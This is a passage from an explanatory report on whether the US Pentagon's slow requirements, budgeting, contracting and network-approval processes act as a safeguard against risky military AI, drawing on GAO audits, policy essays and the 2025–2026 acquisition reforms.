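# Whether defense acquisition bureaucracy slows the adoption of risky military AI

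## The claim that slow purchasing keeps militaries cautious about AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) both for clerical work, such as drafting contracts or forecasting when an aircraft part will wear out, and for work close to the fighting. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets and leave the decision to a person. Under the US military's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator.

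Analysts disagree about how fast risky military AI spreads and whether slow adoption makes anyone safer. Some hold that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) buys everything slowly, including AI, and that this delay is an accidental safeguard. Others answer that war, secrecy and rivalry with China push AI into military use faster than into civilian life. Most of the evidence is American, because US auditors and congressional researchers publish reports on what the Pentagon buys and how long it takes.

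### From a stated need to a unit

Acquisition is the process by which a military decides what it needs, then funds, develops, tests and buys it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also includes upkeep and disposal. In the US, the process begins with a statement of something that forces cannot yet do. Until 2025, a joint process called JCIDS (the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System) checked and approved these statements, but the Pentagon has since abolished it. The project then needs funding, first through the Pentagon's budgeting cycle and then from Congress. A system with an approved requirement and its own line in the multi-year defense budget is called a program of record. Officials sign contracts, companies design and build the system, and typical military users try it under realistic combat conditions, which is called operational testing.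 Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from top officials under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Fielding means delivering the system to the units that will use it in operations. Adoption means that those units use it regularly, which happens later and may involve far fewer systems than the military bought.

### Four premises

*The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) comes closest to stating this claim directly. Morgan Plummer is a former Army officer and Pentagon official who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Plummer concedes that the Pentagon's "slow and steady" handling of AI may be mostly bureaucratic inertia, but argues that this inertia may be all that protects the department from its own enthusiasm.

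The historical examples used to support the claim are of armies that reorganized too early. In the 1950s the US Army replaced its regiments with "Pentomic" battle groups designed for a nuclear battlefield, and found them too small to sustain a long fight. In the early 2000s it began redesigning its formations around Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated and unmanned units. The technology never matured, and cancelling the plan cost tens of billions of dollars. These examples fit the claim poorly, because slow procedures did not stop the Army from making either mistake, and Plummer blames the budget process for stretching the Pentomic episode to nearly a decade. Plummer's essay also opposes only rebuilding the force around AI, and favors using AI aggressively wherever it is ready.

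As a general argument about risky AI, the claim rests on four premises.

1. Purchasing, testing and review procedures add long delays. This would be false if AI systems regularly went through the ordinary procedures in months, or if most of the waiting came from something else, such as technology that did not work yet.
2. The delays fall on risky AI at least as much as on safe AI. A finding that maintenance software waits for years while targeting software goes through quickly would sink this premise.
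3. Officials use the time for screening, which means stopping, restricting or fixing a system because a procedure found it unsafe or unreliable. If systems mostly come out of the wait with their faults intact, the premise fails.
4. Few systems pass around the procedures. A record of important AI systems reaching units through emergency purchases, waivers or updates to software already in use would count against this.

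All four have to be true. If the delays are long but nobody uses them to look for faults, a targeting program that confuses ambulances with trucks would arrive in 2032 instead of 2027 with the same fault. If the screening is excellent but the most dangerous systems bypass it, the procedures improve only the systems that were already safer.

Plummer's fallback argument, which depends less on screening, is that delay alone lets the technology mature and operators get used to it. But in the same essay, Plummer asks Congress to require safety certification for every AI system the DoD buys, and wants no AI system in a kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) until an independent team has tried to break it. There would be little need to legislate such checks if the existing delay already provided them.

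### Delay and screening

Delay is the time a procedure adds before fielding, whether or not anyone changes the system as a result. Much military delay has nothing to do with danger. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) gives the example of the Army's physical fitness test, which took twelve years to replace. The Army began work on a replacement in 2013, piloted one version in 2017, made it official in 2022, then reworked it and settled on the present test in June 2025.

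Sometimes a lack of screening causes the delay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapon programs every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the average time to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years. GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, a faster pathway that programs are supposed to complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technologies. Nine programs that started with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them, which slowed them down despite the faster pathway. GAO proposes stricter checks before programs enter the pathway because it expects them to speed up delivery. In this case, more screening would reduce delay, which is the opposite of what the claim implies.

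The 12-year figure is also weak evidence about how long a command waits for new software, because it is an average for the largest hardware programs, such as aircraft and missiles. AI is a small part of what the Pentagon buys. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, put it at roughly 1 percent of the DoD budget in an interview with Rodriguez.

### Three meanings of "risky"

People who call military AI risky may mean different things, and a procedure that addresses one risk can miss the others.

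An unreliable system fails at the task it was built for. In one test that Plummer describes, marines inside a cardboard box advanced on an autonomous weapon system, and its sensors did not detect them. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce false statements that sound confident.

A system with little human control may still be reliable. Steckler points out that total autonomy can save lives when the task is to intercept a missile headed for a city. The concern is who decides to use force and who answers for it, especially when the decision involves weighing likely civilian deaths.

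Other systems could widen or speed up a conflict even when they work as intended and a person approves every strike. One example is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support platform that Palantir supplies to the US military. Steckler cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official as saying that object-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days of the 2026 war with Iran.

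Sullivan (2026) explains in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* how identifying more targets can raise the civilian toll without any malfunction or breach of law. International humanitarian law allows an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military gain. Commanders make that judgment one strike at a time. Each additional lawful target therefore allows for more incidental harm, and the rule sets no limit on the total. According to Sullivan, the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with AI tools.

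Operational testing mainly assesses reliability, and Directive 3000.09 mainly addresses human control. Neither is designed to establish whether fifty times as many targets a day would make a war longer or bloodier. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) places the most urgent current problem in roughly this area, arguing that although autonomous weapons are not new, militaries are now using modern AI in a far wider range of operations than the older, more bounded systems covered.

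### Eight barriers, most of them outside purchasing

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organization GovAI, has compiled the most complete list of what slows the US military's use of AI. Steckler used autonomous drones as a test case and interviewed officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers. Steckler also forecasts what would happen to the barriers in a total war with an equally strong adversary, such as China.

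| Barrier | What it covers | One of Steckler's examples | In a total war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | AI that does not yet work well enough in the field | The best object detectors small enough for a drone perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent help; the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Resistance from individuals and teams | The Army spent a decade treating Shadow drones as helpers for Apache helicopters | Lasts at first, then gives way |
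| Bureaucratic processes | Policies and paperwork at every level | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one attack drone, the Switchblade | Speed up |
| Political obstacles | Resistance from Congress, companies, campaigners and voters | Congressional committees repeatedly blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Factories, labor, parts and funding | US drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output grows; shortages of key parts remain |
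| Testing and evaluation | Repeated trials of safety, performance and reliability | Testing takes 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft, by a RAND estimate | Speeds up, down to some minimum standard |
| Integration complexities | Training units to use a system and trust it | A warship captain put off an AI software update during fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 | Stays hard however urgent the need |
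| Oversight constraints | Human approvals before and during missions | Pilots waited five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some steps speed up; commanders keep their authority |

Only the bureaucratic and testing barriers are strictly acquisition procedures, though the congressional budget is a borderline case. The others would slow adoption even if the Pentagon could buy things immediately. In the warship example, the software was already on the ship, and the caution came from the captain who would have to fight with it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, offers another cause unrelated to paperwork: a military that believes it already leads finds it hard to make the case for disruptive change. Steckler does not estimate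 how much of the delay each barrier causes, so the list cannot show that procedures are the main cause.

The wartime column matters more for the claim. In its forecast, political and bureaucratic constraints weaken early and militaries do less testing. If that is right, any caution the purchasing procedures provide is weakest in wartime, when forces are most likely to use the systems.

Steckler also argues that the bureaucratic, industrial and political barriers should mostly go, but that testing and human oversight should stay in modernized form. This is because equipment that is not ready either sits unused or gets soldiers killed, and because carelessly delegating decisions to machines could lower the threshold for using force and feed escalation. This view is close to the distinction between delay and screening, since Steckler wants less delay and better ways to screen.

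### Normal and abnormal technology

The argument about the Pentagon is part of a broader one about how AI spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They surveyed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One input it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Such failures, along with regulators, impose what they call safety-related speed limits.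 Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that they expect impacts to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their argument, citing classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need separate study. Their argument therefore does not support the claim that slow purchasing keeps militaries cautious about AI, but they do not predict that military AI will spread quickly either.

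Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, makes that prediction in their place and calls military AI "abnormal". Sullivan argues that civilian caution depends on feedback that is weak or absent in war. A doctor who relies on an untested tool risks a lawsuit, but a commander who declines one risks losing to an enemy who used it. Errors hurt people outside the military, since taxpayers pay for failed projects and civilians on the battlefield suffer mistaken strikes. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Sullivan thinks no business would spread its bets this way. Secrecy also weakens feedback. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but few people outside a military can check whether the software identified a target correctly. Sullivan adds that acquisition rules permit fast-track, classified and urgent-need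 purchases, which bears directly on whether few systems bypass the usual procedures.

The three features are plausible reasons to expect speed. The essay offers weaker evidence of how fast adoption actually is, since it picks conspicuous cases and gives no military adoption rate to compare with a civilian one. It also treats access as use, which Narayanan and Kapoor warn against, when it notes that the Pentagon has deployed frontier AI tools to "millions of personnel". In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours.

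Steckler and Sullivan contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Steckler mostly describes autonomous drones, which must be manufactured in quantity and which thousands of soldiers must learn to fly. Sullivan's clearest examples are targeting programs and language models, which a headquarters can start using within weeks of getting access. One military could easily adopt hardware slowly and software quickly, and the two carry different dangers.

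### Witnesses who want more speed

Many people complain that the Pentagon is slow, and most of them want it to go faster. GAO wrote in June 2026 that a "fail slow" pace risks leaving weapons obsolete before they reach the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) records more than a decade of attempts to fix the system and continuing disagreement among analysts over whether those attempts achieved much. Secretary Pete Hegseth made the official case for haste in a January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes one of the memorandum's measures, a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

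These witnesses know the system well, and their agreement is good evidence that its procedures add long delays. But it does not indicate that officials use the time to screen AI systems for risk, and most of the witnesses complain that the time is wasted.

Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, show that such testimony gives the claim little support. Radha Plumb ran the Pentagon's central AI office, and Horowitz, who wrote the 2018 article, also served as a senior defense official. They say the department's pilot projects succeed but then fail to spread, which they consider dangerous because they think the contest with China depends on adoption. They do say that worries about military uses of AI sometimes cause the delay, which supports the claim. But they consider those worries misplaced because, in their account, human oversight and accountability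 rules already guard against catastrophe, which would mean that delay adds nothing to safety.

Their examples also raise doubt about whether the riskiest systems wait longest. They fear the Pentagon will hold back tasks such as drafting contracts and predicting maintenance problems, which are among the least harmful uses of military AI. The program they cite as a success connects data and decisions across military operations centers. It had a first working version in eighteen months and was deployed worldwide six months later. The software closest to combat decisions was therefore the one adopted quickly, though two examples from advocates are weak evidence, and Plumb's own office led the successful program.

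## How requirements, budgets and contracts delay a new system

Different officials approve requirements, budgets and contracts on separate schedules, so a project approved by one group often waits for the next. Software also needs a security authorization before it can run on a military network.

### Setting the requirement

From 2003 to 2025, most large projects started in JCIDS, the joint requirements process. The sponsor, usually one of the military services, wrote an Initial Capabilities Document describing something that forces could not do. After a study of possible solutions, the sponsor wrote a Capability Development Document stating how well the chosen system had to perform. Both documents went through the same reviews. A "gatekeeper" in the service checked the paperwork, other offices commented, the sponsor answered the comments and a service board approved the result. The document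 then moved to the Joint Staff, where a second gatekeeper sent it out for another round of comments and the intelligence, logistics and communications staffs certified it. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), which brings together the services' second-ranking officers under the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave final approval to the most important documents.

Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)*, used the dates on 20 Navy documents submitted between 2016 and 2021 to estimate that a project needed an average of 852 days to get both documents written and approved. The Navy's plan allowed 100 days for circulating and approving a document. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024), which produced the study, later put the average circulation time of the second document alone at 336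 days. Much of the delay was spent waiting for reviews and approvals. In a simulation, merging the two documents cut the total to 444 days, and wider use of a shorter form from Special Operations Command cut it to 309.

The sample is small and comes from one service. The documents were also classified, so the researchers could not see whether the slowest ones described the most complicated systems. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) also found the Joint Staff's records inadequate. Official guidance gave a notional 103 days for the review, but that number was not based on evidence, and the Joint Staff had never measured how long reviews actually took. None of the 12 documents GAO sampled completed the review within 103 days. Their sponsors told GAO that they cared more about a good document than a fast approval, which is one of the few signs that anyone used the time productively.

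Joint review mainly served to make the services' equipment work together. Mansouri and colleagues show why it matters with the example of the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, when Army units relied on radios, the marines mostly used internet chat, and the two struggled to communicate. Checking that one service's drone can send video to another service's headquarters is worthwhile screening, but it doesn't test whether the software analyzing the video is accurate.

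A requirement can still affect AI safety later, because testers judge a system against the performance its sponsor specified. If nobody states how often targeting software may mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, the testers have no pass mark. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for building its principles into the requirements that the JROC approves. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports, citing a GAO audit, that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. By then Pentagon leaders had also told the JROC to stop approving most requirements.

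Some AI never went through the ordinary JCIDS process. JCIDS had a faster path for software and another for urgent wartime needs, and programs on the middle tier of acquisition could bypass JCIDS. The 852-day figure applies to the ordinary process, which sponsors of software tools could often avoid.

### Getting into the budget

The Pentagon's budget cycle has four phases, called planning, programming, budgeting and execution. In planning, the Pentagon's leaders set priorities. In programming, each service turns those priorities into a five-year spending plan. In budgeting, the services work out the first year in detail, the Defense Secretary's staff reviews the figures, and the President sends a request to Congress. In execution, the Pentagon spends the money after Congress appropriates it. The phases overlap, so at any time the Pentagon is spending one year's money, defending the next year's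 request in Congress and planning the year after that.

Suppose that in January 2027 a command decides it needs software to sort drone video, and that the software will be a new program with its own budget line.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The command identifies the need; the services finished their fiscal 2028 proposals months ago |
| February 1, 2027 | The President's fiscal 2028 request is due in Congress |
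| Spring and summer 2027 | The service finds room for the software in its fiscal 2029 plan |
| Autumn 2027 | The Secretary's staff reviews the plan |
| February 7, 2028 | The President's fiscal 2029 request is due in Congress |
| October 1, 2028 | Fiscal 2029 begins, and the money arrives if Congress has passed the appropriation |

The wait from the start of January 2027 to October 1, 2028 is 21 months if nobody rejects the request along the way and the requirement is already approved. At the old JCIDS average, a sponsor who began on January 1, 2027 would have had both documents approved in early May 2029, seven months after the money could have arrived.

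Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which funds the government at roughly the previous year's level. It normally bars the Pentagon from "new starts", projects that Congress did not fund the year before. The video software would be a new start, so it would have to wait while older programs continued to receive money. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defense appropriation in late March 2024, almost six months into the fiscal year. A similar delay in fiscal 2029 would extend the wait to about 27 months.

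AI changes a great deal in that time. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half its attempts. If the trend held, time horizons would grow roughly 57-fold in 21 months and 180-fold in 27 months. The trend may not hold, and a longer horizon on software tasks does not make a model proportionately better at sorting drone video. Still, officials who chose a particular model in January 2027 would be paying for a very old one by the time the money came, and any safety test they had run on it would be out of date.

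The example applies to a new program. A command can often skip most of this calendar by adding software to a program that Congress already funds or by buying licenses from its operating budget. The budget cycle therefore delays new programs more than it delays new AI. A command that already runs a large targeting platform may be able to add a model to it sooner than an office without any program can buy its first maintenance tool.

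Nobody in the budget cycle is responsible for determining whether a system is safe. Reviewers ask what it costs, what it would displace and who wants it. Members of Congress can refuse to fund a weapon they consider dangerous, but they rely on other people's tests to judge the danger. The cycle may also encourage officials to commit too early. According to Legis1, which summarizes GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), programs have to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. Program offices then have an incentive to sign large contracts quickly so that nobody moves the money elsewhere. An official who has waited two years for funding and fears losing it is in a poor position to stop and look for faults.

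### Contracts and milestones

Once the money is available, the program office publishes what it wants, companies submit proposals, and a contracting officer signs a contract with the winner. A losing company can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has up to 100 days to decide, and work usually stops in the meantime.

Large programs on the traditional path must also pass Milestone A before they start maturing their technology, Milestone B before full development and Milestone C before production. At each milestone, a senior official reviews the cost estimate, test plan and purchasing strategy, then approves or refuses. For most programs, that official is the service's top acquisition executive. Since January 2020 the Pentagon has had six acquisition pathways, and programs on the software pathway skip these milestones. In March 2025 Hegseth made that pathway the preferred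 one for all software development in weapon systems.

GAO has the best figures on how long the whole effort takes. Its July 2026 assessment covers 75 major defense acquisition programs, a category that generally starts at $1 billion in development spending or $4.5 billion in procurement. GAO counts the months from program start to initial operational capability, when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programs that had reached this point took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it and were expected to take an average of 149 months. The remaining 15 had either no date or a classified one.

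Slow programs stay in the unfinished group longer, so the higher figure does not prove that newer programs are slower. It probably understates the delay in unfinished programs, though, because GAO left out six that had missed their old dates and not yet set new ones. GAO also found eight programs that had postponed tests or production decisions without moving the delivery date that depended on them. The figure also excludes much of the time spent on requirements, because a program normally needs an approved requirement before it can start.

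Most of those years go into building the system. GAO lists immature technology, software deficiencies and poor test results among the causes of delay. The paperwork adds to the delay by fixing requirements years in advance, which keeps engineers working toward a specification that no longer meets users' needs. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion developing a new ground control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition executive recommended canceling it in late 2025. GAO had warned in 2019 that the program was not incorporating user feedback and that unresolved problems were piling up.

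The milestones include a check that is close to screening for AI. At or before Milestone B, officials rate the maturity of a program's critical technologies from 1 to 9. Level 7 means that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. The F-15EX fighter entered the middle tier, a faster family of pathways, with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and moved to full-rate production within five years. The Army's XM30 infantry vehicle also entered the middle tier, but its program office took seven years to identify its critical technologies, and several turned out to be immature. Ten other programs have started on the middle tier since 2018 without identifying theirs.

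An honest assessment of this kind would catch an AI system that works only in the laboratory. It would be less useful for catching one that works in the demonstration but fails under other conditions, such as a vision model that performs well over desert and badly over snow. It also does not cover human control or escalation.

### Permission to run on a network

An authority to operate (ATO) is a senior official's written decision to accept the security risk of running a system on a given network. To get one, the developers list the data the system will handle, choose protections from a standard catalog and document how they applied them. Assessors check the work, and the official then signs, asks for changes or refuses. The process takes months, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), which describes a plan to shorten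 it.

This delay especially affects AI tools. Many were built for commercial clouds, not military ones. The Pentagon keeps its unclassified, secret and top-secret networks apart, so a tool approved for one may need separate approval for the next, and officials do not always accept each other's approvals. A major update can also reopen the review. If a company replaces its model every few months and each replacement needs months of checking, military users will often be at least one version behind.

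ATO reviews check a system's cybersecurity, which matters for AI because an intruder who altered the data behind a targeting program could misdirect strikes without anyone noticing. Pentagon policy also requires nearly all acquisition programs to undergo repeated cybersecurity tests, including some in which testers play the attacker. But an official can correctly authorize a well-protected system that misidentifies what it sees. The amount of review also depends mainly on how sensitive the data and network are, not on how much harm a mistake would do. A chatbot that drafts contracts on a secret network may face much the same review as software that recommends targets there.

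### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS in a memo dated August 20, 2025. A version dated November 7, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), directs the JROC to stop approving individual services' requirements as far as the law permits, so each service now approves its own. The few documents that still need joint approval get one round of comments and a decision within 15 days. The JROC instead ranks the joint force's main operational problems each year, and a new board recommends money for solving them from a reserve that begins with the fiscal 2027 budget cycle.

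This removes the joint half of the old process. The services' half remains, although the memo instructs them to cut reviews that add little value. Official slides on the replacement, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, say the new process will not require consensus. One service official welcomed the speed but asked, in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The memo also forbids any new layer of review that might hold up fielding, so anyone who wanted to add a check for AI risk at the requirements stage would now have to get around that ban.

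Another reform replaces program executive officers with Portfolio Acquisition Executives, who each run a group of related programs. It is meant to let one person drop an unnecessary requirement or shift effort from a failing program to a promising one without asking several other offices. Congress disagreed over how much power to give these executives. In competing bills, the Senate wanted to let them change requirements on their own, while the House wanted them to keep reporting through their commands (Defense One, 2026).

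The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which Congress passed in December 2025, supports managing programs in portfolios. According to GAO, it also requires the Secretary to ensure that the acquisition system delivers capabilities "expeditiously" and cost-effectively, and it favors commercial products. It calls for direct engagement with users, experiments and repeated revision. These last provisions could improve screening, because if a system does not work, soldiers who try it early can say so before the Pentagon has bought thousands.

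Other changes could weaken screening. The Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition strategy raises the possibility of a pathway for delivering whole kill chains within 24 months, using products already on the market. It also suggests that technology assessments during rapid prototyping could cover only how the parts fit together. That would narrow the maturity check, the part of the milestone process most likely to catch unreliable AI.

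In July 2026 the Army gave its Portfolio Acquisition Executives authority over materiel release (Edwards, 2026, *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*). Materiel release is the Army's decision that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable enough to issue to troops. An executive who knows a program well may make that decision faster and with better information. But the executive also has to deliver quickly, and will find it harder than an outsider would to refuse a release.

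The boldest effort to reduce delay concerns counter-drone weapons. In a memo dated September 28, 2026, which the Pentagon released in October, Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. He also ordered a single approval process that would cut ATO times from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing. A counter-drone task force will keep a shared library of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. As Vincent describes the plan, much of it would remove delay while keeping the screening, because a second base installing a jammer could reuse the first base's hazard assessment.

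A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated November 5, is harder to defend on safety grounds. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. A reviewer who refuses a weapon because it might fire on a civilian aircraft therefore creates the same kind of record as one who ignored the request. The recent surge of unauthorized drones over US bases is a good reason to hurry, but the rule discourages reviewers from refusing a weapon even when refusal is right.

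### Whether deliveries have become faster

The reforms have not so far sped up acquisition, at least for the largest programs. GAO's average delivery time for major programs, about 12 years, rose slightly between its 2025 and 2026 assessments. Most of the data behind the 2026 figure predate the reforms, and because these programs can last a decade or more, the average would fall slowly even if the reforms worked perfectly. The time it takes to approve a requirement would be an earlier sign of progress. But the Joint Staff never had reliable figures for approval times under JCIDS, and it expected to finish repairing the tracking system in September 2025, weeks after Hegseth ordered the process closed, so there will be no sound baseline for judging whether the replacement is faster.

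Earlier reforms give little reason for confidence. *Required to Fail*, by Patt and Greenwalt, argued for abolishing JCIDS because it took more than 800 days to validate requirements. Defense News' *Burn it down* (2025) reports that the pair counted at least ten failed attempts to fix it. One was the 2018 revision, which Congress ordered partly to save time. It gave the services more control over their requirements, but the documents that missed the 103-day mark in GAO's sample went through this revised process. The six pathways of 2020 were meant to fit the procedure to the product, yet GAO found in 2024 and again in 2025 that the Pentagon was still struggling to carry out its reforms. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) blames Pentagon incentives that reward continuity over experiment.

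The 2025 reforms go further than most because they abolish a process instead of adjusting it. The services have carried them out unevenly. *Space Force Establishes 9 PAEs* (Collins, 2026) reports that only four of the Space Force's nine Portfolio Acquisition Executive posts had permanent appointees in July 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, compares each service's plans with the practices of leading companies and finds that the plans do not fully let portfolio managers make trade-offs or develop systems in repeated cycles. GAO says this is partly because the services are reluctant to give the managers full power, and partly because requirements, budgets and acquisition are hard to join after being run separately for so long.

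## Why prototypes fail to become funded programs

A company can often get Pentagon money for an AI prototype within months. Persuading the Pentagon to buy the system in quantity can take years, and many companies never manage it. Defense officials call the gap between a prototype and a funded program, known as a program of record, the "valley of death." Most projects that end there seem to do so because nobody with a budget was ready to take them over, not because they were dangerous, so the gap doesn't seem to be even a crude safeguard against risky AI.

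### From a prototype to a budget line

Congress funds research separately from purchases of finished equipment, and most prototypes depend on research money. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to bring in commercial technology, has the best-documented process. A military partner brings DIU a problem, and DIU advertises it. Companies answer with a few pages or slides, the most promising ones make a pitch, and DIU signs prototype agreements with one or more of them. These are "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. DIU aims to sign within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal, but GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) found that the average between fiscal 2016 and 2023 was about 172 days. The company then has 12 to 24 months to build the prototype and show that it works.

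DIU sets no expected duration for the transition from prototype to funded program. It doesn't operate drones or submarines itself, so a service or command has to want the product enough to train people on it and pay for its upkeep. A new budget line takes about two years even if nobody objects, so a program office that waits for the prototype to succeed before requesting money will have none to spend when it does. DIU officials told GAO that a prototype may work and still stall because the program office cannot secure long-term funding.

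Meanwhile, the company has to pay its engineers. A large contractor can move them to another program, but a startup with one product usually depends on investors to keep paying them. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2022 DIU Transitions Impact Memo*, investors judge whether the Pentagon is serious about new suppliers by whether it gives them production contracts. A startup without such a contract may therefore struggle to raise the money it needs while it waits for one.

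A prototype can take years to win a production contract after it is ready. The Navy wanted a small underwater drone to identify objects on the ocean floor, and two prototypes were ready in 2019. In 2023, the Navy gave one of them a production contract worth up to $350 million, which Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024) describes as the largest award to come out of DIU's work. The other still had no buyer at the end of fiscal 2023.

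Congress and the Pentagon have tried to fund products during the wait between prototype and regular funding. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DIU about $589 million to help get products into the field. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2025), Doug Beck testified as DIU's director that $15 million of flexible money took the Army from an idea for small infantry drones to the first deliveries in six months. A separate Pentagon fund for small firms gave five companies between $30 million and $42 million each in fiscal 2025, according to *OUSD R&E’s APFIT Program Boosts Small Business Innovation with Record Funding Level* (2025), a news release from OUSD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering organization. In March 2026 Congress renewed the government's small-business research programs until September 2031 and added "Strategic Breakthrough Awards" to bridge the gap, as Navy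 STP's *Spring 2026 Transitions Newsletter* (2026) reports. Such money supports a product temporarily or pays for a first batch, but a service still has to put the product in its own budget afterwards, as Beck said the Army was doing with the infantry drones.

### How many prototypes get through

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) reported that 51 percent of its completed prototype projects had led to production by the end of fiscal 2023. Its director, Doug Beck, put the figure at 56 percent a year later. But of all 450 prototype agreements DIU had signed by the end of fiscal 2023, only 62, or 14 percent, had led to production.

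The 14 percent figure is too pessimistic because it includes prototypes that companies were still building. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) also often pays several companies to attempt the same job, so some are bound to lose. The 51 percent figure covers only projects with at least one completed prototype, and DIU defines success generously, counting any production or service contract with a federal agency. Its memo on fiscal 2022 also counts listings on a government price schedule, a catalog from which agencies may order but don't have to. DIU values the 62 contracts at $5.5 billion, but that is a ceiling, and agencies may spend far less.

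Data for the Pentagon as a whole are worse. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the department committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal 2024 and $2 billion to production agreements of the same type. The difference does not measure how many prototypes failed, because production comes years after the prototype and offices often switch to a standard contract for it. They had done so or planned to for 10 of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined. The Pentagon does not systematically track those standard contracts, so it does not know how many of its prototypes it went on to buy. When officials compiled a list by hand for fiscal 2023, only seven of the 48 contracts they reported were standard production contracts.

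Small-business research awards are a third source of evidence. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) found no systematic tracking of what happened to the technologies, so it followed the companies instead. Of 5,919 firms that won Pentagon awards between 2012 and 2020, 63 percent later received other federal funding. Most of the later Pentagon money was for more research. Only 15 percent received procurement contracts, and it is unclear whether that is a share of all the firms or only of those with later Pentagon funding. Company data is also an imperfect guide to what happened to the technologies, because a firm may sell the military something unrelated to its research award, and the data may not show when a larger contractor buys a firm and builds its invention into a weapon.

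None of these measures counts prototypes that the military uses but never buys in quantity. In DIU's Harmonious Rook project, companies used commercial data and machine learning to detect interference with satellite navigation. Officials told GAO in 2024 that three of the four prototypes were already supplying data for operations in several organizations. An AI system can therefore influence military operations without becoming a program of record.

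### Replicator

The Pentagon's most public attempt to turn prototypes into funded programs began on August 28, 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator initiative. Its goal was to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, all of them "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and officials drew on the example of Ukraine, which by some estimates was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. They also hoped to develop a method that the services could repeat for other technologies.

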